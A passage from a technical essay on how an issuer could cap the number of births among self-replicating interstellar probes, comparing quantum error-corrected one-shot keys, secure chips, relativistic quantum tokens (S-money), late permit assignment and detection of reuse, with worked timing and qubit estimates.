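Error correction could make up for shorter-lived qubits without violating the no-cloning theorem. Ordinary computers correct errors by storing extra copies of the data. SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform “Quantum Surgery” To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) explains that the quantum method instead spreads information across several entangled qubits, so that no single qubit contains all of it.

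The simplest code changes a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

a|000⟩ + b|111⟩.

Three copies would instead be three separate qubits, each in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring them could give mixed results such as 001, which the encoded state never produces.

To find an error, the computer checks whether qubits 1 and 2 match and whether qubits 2 and 3 match, without measuring any qubit individually. If qubit 2 has flipped, the state is a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. Both pairs mismatch, so the computer flips qubit 2 back. The checks have the same results for both parts of the superposition, so they reveal nothing about a or b. This code corrects only flips between 0 and 1, but larger codes also correct errors in the relationship between the two parts.

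If a parent divides the encoded key into two groups of qubits, at most one group can be enough to rebuild the whole key. Rebuilding it from each group separately would produce two copies, which the no-cloning theorem forbids.

In some experiments, error correction has only just begun to help. In *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes*, Tham, Goldman and colleagues (2026) report a lifetime of 3.95 seconds for a corrected qubit and 3.84 seconds for the bare qubits, a difference well within the margin of error. They also discarded runs in which an ion had left its proper states. A probe can't discard its only key, but simulations suggested that resetting the ion instead would raise the error rate by only 10 to 17 per cent.

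The lowest error rate comes from Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used 73 physical qubits to protect one encoded, or logical, qubit and measured about five errors per million rounds of checking. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Google's Willow chip in comparable tests.

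For storage, how quickly the error rate falls as the code grows matters more than the rate itself. Lavasani and colleagues measure a code's size by its distance d, an odd number that indicates how many errors the code can withstand. Each time d rose by 2, the error rate fell by a factor of about 12. A code of distance d uses (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, including those that check for errors.

Suppose a probe checks its key once a second, or about 1.3 billion times during the flight, and the factor of 12 continues to hold. The table shows what the probe would need for a 99 per cent chance of arriving with an intact key. The two larger sizes are the estimates for one-shot keys at λ = 128, without constant factors.

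| Logical qubits in the key | Errors allowed per round | Distance | Total physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a trillion | 19 | 541 |
| 128 | 6 in 100 trillion | 23 | about 100,000 |
| 16,384 | 5 in 10 quadrillion | 27 | about 18 million |

These numbers are modest for a civilization that can build starships, but the calculation extrapolates a long way from a rate based on three failures in 29,000 runs, each only 20 rounds long. Checking more often would require a larger code, while checking less often would give errors more time to build up. The calculation also assumes that errors remain independent, but a burst of radiation could damage many qubits at once, and a power cut or failed laser could destroy the whole key.

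A convincing test would preserve one logical qubit for billions of rounds with an error rate close to those in the table. The equipment would also have to run continuously and unattended for more than 40 years. If it failed in flight, the probe would arrive unable to reproduce, which would harm the expedition but not breach the limit on births.

### Making the key on arrival

A daughter machine might avoid the storage problem by generating its key when it reaches the next star, but nobody would have signed the new public key. It could carry an ordinary signing key from when it was built and use that to approve the quantum key, but nothing would stop it from approving two.

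A parent probe could approve its daughter's key from a distance. The parent would first approve the birth with an ordered signature and name its own next one-shot key. On arrival, the daughter would radio back its new public key, and the parent would sign it with that one-shot key. The 8.5-year delay between neighbouring stars would not grow as the probes spread, because each daughter would contact its parent rather than a register at home.

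However, the parent would have to preserve its signing key until the daughter's message arrived, almost 47 years after the daughter left. The key would be stored at a base near a star instead of on a spacecraft. This would be easier than storage in flight because power would be plentiful and the parent could make replacement parts, but the parent would also have to survive and stay in contact.

As with a register, the daughter could avoid the wait by sending its request before it arrived, but it would then have to preserve the key for the last 7.7 years of the flight. The issuer could approve new keys without storing a quantum key of its own, because verifiers already trust it not to sign twice. However, consulting the issuer would bring back the growing delays of a central register.

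### What a probe could build locally

Every daughter in these schemes needs a secure chip or a quantum computer, and the parent has to make it or carry it. Marinko (2026) argues in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that manufacturing may be the hardest part of self-replication. Industry on Earth concentrates ores with the help of gravity, water and air, which an asteroid lacks. Metal production needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making those linings requires a furnace.

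Electronics are a greater obstacle. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components and would receive the rest from home. Marinko points out that the remaining parts are the hardest to make, including semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. A chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialized inputs, and a probe would have to replace all of them.

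Readers of the essay replied that rotation could replace gravity, that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, and that others contain carbon compounds that might provide insulation. One reader recalled a chemist who thought engineers could solve the furnace-lining problem within a decade or two, but considered semiconductors by far the biggest hurdle. Another suggested that a probe might copy everything except its delicate electronics, whose supply would then limit the number of replications.

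An issuer wants that limit, so supplied chips look stronger than any scheme in which probes make their own. Extracting a private key from a supplied chip doesn't help the parent, because each daughter still needs a physical chip. But the chip must be necessary throughout the daughter's working life. If the daughter needed it only to start, the parent could remove it afterwards and use it to start another.

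A supply of chips would also have to last. Marinko notes that engineers have almost no experience of machines more than about 50 years old, and cites Voyager, which has survived through redundancy and by switching off instruments. He considers voyages of tens of thousands of years, so some of his concerns about ageing apply less to a 42.5-year flight. But each generation passes its unused chips to the next, so those for the 24th generation would have spent about a thousand years in flight, exposed to radiation while their materials slowly changed.

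If a probe can make microchips, it can replace old ones and the line can continue indefinitely. The same factory would also give the parent practice copies and at least some of the tools for examining and altering its own secure chip. A probe that cannot make chips has only a limited stock of them, but this does not protect the private keys inside, because the TEE.fail attack required far simpler equipment than a chip factory.

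Marinko asks for a detailed plan of every step from raw asteroid material to finished machine parts, with no supplies from Earth. If someone demonstrated that such a plan could also produce microchips, this would show that the scarcity of supplied chips alone cannot limit how many machines are built. Until then, an issuer has better reason to rely on scarce chips than on a locally made chip whose secrets must be kept from the factory that built it.

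## Must the place of use be fixed in advance?

A trusted counter can stop a parent from using a permit twice, but it also ties the permit to one machine. If that machine fails, no other machine can use the permit. An issuer could avoid this by leaving the place of use open until it knew which probes had survived, provided that only one probe could end up with each permit.

Assigning a permit to a probe is less restrictive than assigning it to a star, because the probe can change course and use the permit wherever it arrives. But a probe that has lost contact can't give its permits to another expedition.

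### Three silent expeditions

Suppose an issuer divides 1,000 permits among ten expeditions, so each leaves for a different star with 100. Three stop transmitting before any of the ten has arrived. If those three have failed, their 300 permits can't be used, and the other seven can produce at most 700 births.

The issuer could send 300 new permits to the surviving expeditions, but this is safe only if the silent probes are dead. A probe with a broken transmitter is as silent as a wreck, but it can still mine an asteroid and build daughters. If all three expeditions are alive, reissuing their permits allows 1,300 births. Waiting longer doesn't show whether a silent probe is dead, just as it doesn't resolve the unanswered payment request that Zhu and Wang describe. A telescope might show that a probe was alive, but seeing no activity would not prove that it was dead.

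Issuing extra permits at the start doesn't solve the problem either. An issuer that expected to lose three expeditions in ten could send out 1,429 permits to get about 1,000 births. If every expedition survived, there would be 1,429 births.

An expiry date is more useful. The issuer could wait until the old permits had expired and then replace them. A silent but working probe would no longer accept its expired permits. Safety would then depend on the probe's clock. At a tenth of light speed, time dilation makes a clock fall about 78 days behind over a 42.5-year flight, which the issuer can allow for. A clock that stopped or restarted from an old backup would be more dangerous, because the probe might go on using expired permits. A working expedition that arrived late would also lose its permits.

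If the issuer relied on detecting reuse afterwards, it could replace the 300 permits immediately. If a silent expedition turned out to have survived, the probes could then cancel any excess permits they had not yet used.

### Backups and second uses

Backup copies create the same conflict. Suppose probe A has a licence for one birth, and probe B, ten light years away, has a copy that it may use if it hears nothing from A for 50 years. The backup works as intended if A is dead, but if only A's transmitter has failed, both probes build a daughter. B could avoid this by never using the copy just because A is silent, but then the copy would be useless after a sudden accident.

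A safer kind of backup divides the power to approve a birth among several secure chips, as in the earlier example of a probe that needs approvals from five of its seven. If three approvals were enough, the probe could lose four chips instead of two and still reproduce, but two separate groups of three could approve different daughters. A birth must therefore always require approval from more than half of the chips.

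Quantum tokens have a similar limit. Some photons always get lost, so a bank has to accept incomplete tokens. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) explains that if the bank tolerates losses of 50 per cent, a dishonest customer can split one token in half and spend both halves.

The seven chips could be at different stars so that no single accident would destroy the licence, but a parent would then have to wait years for their approvals. Keeping the chips together avoids the delay, but the licence is lost if the whole probe is destroyed. A one-shot key cannot be backed up because nobody can copy it.

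### Letting several reports choose one star

In fixed-path money, the customer tells the bank's agent where the token will be valid next. Kent also describes a more general form of S-money, in which the place where the token is valid depends on information from several points. At each point, one of the customer's agents makes a statement to one of the bank's agents, who sends it to the bank's other agents.

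An agent at point Q accepts the token only if the statements he has received establish, under the agreed rules, that the token is valid at Q and not valid at any point spacelike separated from Q.

For example, an issuer might have one licence and two candidate stars, X and Y, eight light years apart. A bit b decides between them, with 0 for X and 1 for Y. Three survey probes determine b by majority vote. They are spaced evenly around a circle midway between the stars, and each is five light years from both. The issuer has a trusted agent with each survey probe and at each star.

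1. At year 0, each survey probe votes 0 or 1 and reports its vote to the agent beside it.
2. The agent sends the same vote to both stars.
3. At year 5, all three votes reach X and Y.
4. The agent at each star works out the majority. The agent at the winning star approves the birth, and the other refuses.

If the votes are 0, 1 and 0, both agents find that b is 0, so only X may build a daughter. The agents have the same votes and apply the same rule, so they do not need to contact each other, which would take eight years. The example adapts one of Kent's, in which data from points on the equator determine which of the two poles can accept a token.

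A fixed-path licence would be slower than the general scheme. If it waited at one survey probe, the other votes would take 5.2 years to arrive, and the decision another five years to reach the stars. The general scheme saves more than five years because each vote travels directly to both stars.

Two matching votes are enough for a decision, as in Hellerstein's election. If an agent has received one vote for each star and nothing from the third probe, it must refuse.

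Without the agents beside the survey probes, a dishonest survey probe could send 0 to X and 1 to Y. If the other two votes were split, each star would receive a majority in its own favour, and a daughter would be built at both.

Kent also allows a token to be divided according to the reports received. In one of his examples, a customer may spend ten credits at a single market, or up to seven in total at as many as three markets on the same continent. An issuer could likewise allow ten births at one rich star or seven spread over three poorer ones. This would let the issuer take conditions at the stars into account, which it can't do with an equal division before launch.

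### Choosing later and in secret

Some versions of S-money use quantum signals to hide the customer's choice from the bank. In the early versions, she had to choose where the token would be valid while the bank was sending her the photons. Sending them could take several seconds, a long time for a high-speed trader. In *Flexible quantum tokens in spacetime*, Kent and Pitalúa-García (2020) separate the choice from the photon transmission, so choosing requires only a short ordinary message.

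With two possible places, Q₀ and Q₁, the scheme works as follows.

1. Well in advance, the bank sends the customer a series of photons. It prepares each one in one of two bases, which are different ways of representing a bit.
2. The customer picks a random bit x and measures every photon in basis x. Her results are ordinary data, and she sends copies to her agents at both places.
3. When she is ready to choose, she picks b, the number of the place she wants, and sends the bank m = x ⊕ b.
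4. The bank forwards m to its agents at both places.
5. Her agent at the chosen place presents the results. The bank's agent at Qᵢ looks only at the photons that the bank prepared in basis m ⊕ i, and accepts the token if nearly all of those results are correct.

Suppose x is 1 and the customer chooses Q₀, so m is 1. The agent at Q₀ checks the photons prepared in basis 1, which is the basis the customer used, and her results are correct. The agent at Q₁ checks those prepared in basis 0. The customer measured them in the wrong basis, so about half of her results are wrong and the agent rejects the token.

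The customer can copy her results as often as she likes, but they pass at only one place. She can't get good results for both bases because measuring a photon in one basis destroys the information the other would have revealed. The bank can't work out b from m because it doesn't know x.

More places require more bits, and ten are enough for 1,024 stars.

The customer can choose the place of use at any point from which a signal can reach every candidate place in time. If two stars are D light years apart, at least one must be D/2 light years or more from the point of choice. If the licence must be usable at either star on the same date, the customer must choose at least D/2 years before that date. That is four years for the stars in the example, but 50,000 years for stars at opposite edges of the Galaxy.

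### Experiments with quantum tokens

Jiang, Kent and colleagues (2024) reported the first full demonstration in *Experimental practical quantum tokens with transaction time advantage*. They set up laboratories representing the bank and the customer at two pairs of sites in Shandong, China. The bank's source produced photons in pairs, so detecting one photon confirmed that the other was on its way to the customer. Making a token of 10,048 bits took about five minutes. The customer then stored it as ordinary data and could have waited years before choosing where to spend it.

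The customer's laboratory sent the second site a copy of the token and a random dummy token. After choosing a site, the laboratory presented the real token there and the dummy at the other, so that the bank could not learn the choice early by seeing which site was active.

The system had an overall efficiency of 88.24 per cent. When the customer's equipment missed a photon, it recorded a random bit, because reporting the loss could have helped a dishonest bank discover the measurement basis. About half of these random bits were wrong, which accounts for most of the 6 per cent error rate. The bank accepted tokens with error rates of up to 9.4 per cent.

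| | Within Jinan | Yiyuan to Mazhan |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 426 m | 51.60 km |
| Length of optical fibre | 2.766 km | 60.54 km |
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 |
| Average error rate | 6.02% | 6.00% |
| Time from choice to validation | 15.34 microseconds | 304.20 microseconds |
| Time for the bank's agents to check with each other | 27.66 microseconds, by the same fibre | 344 microseconds, by light in a straight line |
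| Time saved | 12.32 microseconds | 39.80 microseconds |

Jiang and colleagues calculate that a dishonest customer would have at most about a one in 180 million chance of getting a token accepted at both sites, assuming the bank's agents are honest and can communicate securely.

The result within Jinan is less impressive than it looks, because the fibre took a long route between two nearby sites. A direct radio check over 426 metres would have taken about 3 microseconds, much less than the quantum scheme. The result from Yiyuan to Mazhan is stronger because the scheme was faster than an ideal straight-line check. In both cases, the scheme saves time because the choice crosses the distance only once, whereas the check needs two crossings. Between stars, it could therefore halve the delay.

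Trials on commercial equipment have had mixed results. The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum, Mitsui Send Unforgeable Quantum Tokens Over 10-Kilometer Fibre Network* (2024) is a company press release about a trial in Tokyo that used NEC devices. In *Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (2026), Hanouz, Kaplan and colleagues tried a similar protocol on standard quantum key distribution equipment. The equipment detected only about 0.056 per cent of the photons, 37 times too few for security in one run and 130 times too few in another. The tokens were therefore insecure, and making one secure token would have taken several years. Hanouz and colleagues think better light sources and detectors could close the gap.

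A customer who could store the quantum state itself would not need to announce a choice in advance. Kent notes that this would require less of the bank, whose agents would only have to check the token when it arrived. The difficulty is storing the state for the whole flight. In *Practical quantum tokens* (2026), Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues cite a coherence time of up to 18 hours for rare-earth ions, three times the record that Sa and colleagues give. A 42.5-year flight would last about 21,000 times as long as those 18 hours.

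*Demonstration of quantum-digital payments* (2023) presents a scheme that is meant to work without trusted agents or long-term storage. Jiang and colleagues object that if two separate providers can approve payments, the customer can spend the same credit with each. With only one provider, the customer has to exchange messages with it, so the scheme is no faster than an ordinary check. A probe using a single provider would have to return to a distant register.

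### Probes as the issuer's agents

S-money requires a trusted agent at every place where the token might be used, and a signal to each agent from the place where the choice is made. An issuer could therefore choose only among stars that a probe had already reached or was travelling to.

A daughter's verifier can't fill this role alone because it doesn't yet exist when the choice is made. It has to get the result from its parent, which could misreport it. The issuer can prevent this by signing a statement such as "licence 4711 is valid at star X, for the probe with this key". The daughter's verifier would then require both this statement and the parent's approval of its fresh challenge.

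The signer must never sign two different choices, so choosing later still requires a trusted counter unless the issuer makes every choice itself.

Probes would gain little from the quantum part of the scheme. Jiang and colleagues point out that a customer who gives up her privacy does not need it, and an issuer has no reason to keep its probes' choices private.

Quantum tokens would also add a weakness. A verifier needs a secret list of how the bank prepared each photon to check them, but needs no secret to check a signature. A parent that read this list from a verifier could make a token that would pass at any star.

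### Sending permits late

An issuer could apply the same principle to the ten expeditions by keeping all 1,000 permits at home until the probes were about to arrive. For simplicity, suppose that every destination is 4.25 light years away and that the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If the issuer sends the permits 38.25 years after launch, they will arrive with the probes 42.5 years after launch.

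By then, the latest signals the issuer can have received are those the probes sent about 34.8 years after launch. The issuer divides the permits among the expeditions that were still transmitting. It doesn't need to know whether the silent ones are dead, because they have never had any permits to use. A working probe with a broken transmitter could not reproduce, but the limit of 1,000 births would hold.

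A probe that failed during the last 7.7 years of its flight could still strand permits. If the three failures were equally likely at any time during the flight, the expected number of stranded permits would fall from 300 to about 65.

Later generations could use the same method. A parent could keep its daughters' permits and send them shortly before the daughters reached their stars. But the parent would have to keep working for almost 40 years after the daughters left, and its secure chip would have to prevent it from sending any permit to more than one daughter.

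The signal assigning a licence may be lost. Suppose two probes are waiting at X and Y, and the issuer assigns a licence to Y. The outcome depends on what each probe does if it hears nothing.

| Signal reaches | Both probes refuse without a signal | X may build without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | Y builds | Y builds |
| Y only | Y builds | X and Y both build |
| X only | Neither builds | Neither builds |
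| Neither | Neither builds | X builds |

Letting X build by default means the licence still gets used if both signals are lost, but it allows two births if only the signal to X is lost. A strict limit therefore requires each probe to refuse to build if it receives no signal. The issuer can safely repeat its signal because every copy assigns the licence to the same probe. But if Y stays silent, the issuer can't switch the licence to X, because Y may have received the first signal and used the licence.

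### The five approaches compared

The table assumes that every daughter's verifier is intact. It covers the rule of one place of use without the hardware or one-shot keys that could enforce it.

| Approach | Delay before a birth | Flexibility | If a probe is lost | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record, kept by the issuer | A round trip to the register, from 8.5 years at the nearest star to 200,000 years across the Galaxy | High: any probe may apply to use a licence | Other probes can use its unused licences, but losing the register stops all births | The register must never approve one licence twice |
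| One place of use per licence | No interstellar wait if assigned before departure | Low, unless the issuer or parent holds permits back and assigns them late | Its permits are stranded | Each owner must use or divide its permits only once |
| Hardware that cannot be copied | No interstellar wait | Moderate: a parent can divide permits among daughters, but nobody can send chips by radio | Its chips and permits are lost | Secure chips must resist the probes that carry them, and probes must not be able to make supplied chips |
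| Keys that sign only once | No interstellar wait if the key survives the flight | Low: a new licence must name a key that the probe has already reported | Its key has no backup, so its permitted births are lost | The mathematical assumptions must hold, and the issuer must keep the setup secrets from every probe |
| Detection afterwards | None, but warnings may take years to arrive | High: probes can use copies and resolve conflicts later | Another probe can use a backup copy, at the risk of extra births | Descendants must broadcast their approvals, listen for conflicts and obey warnings |
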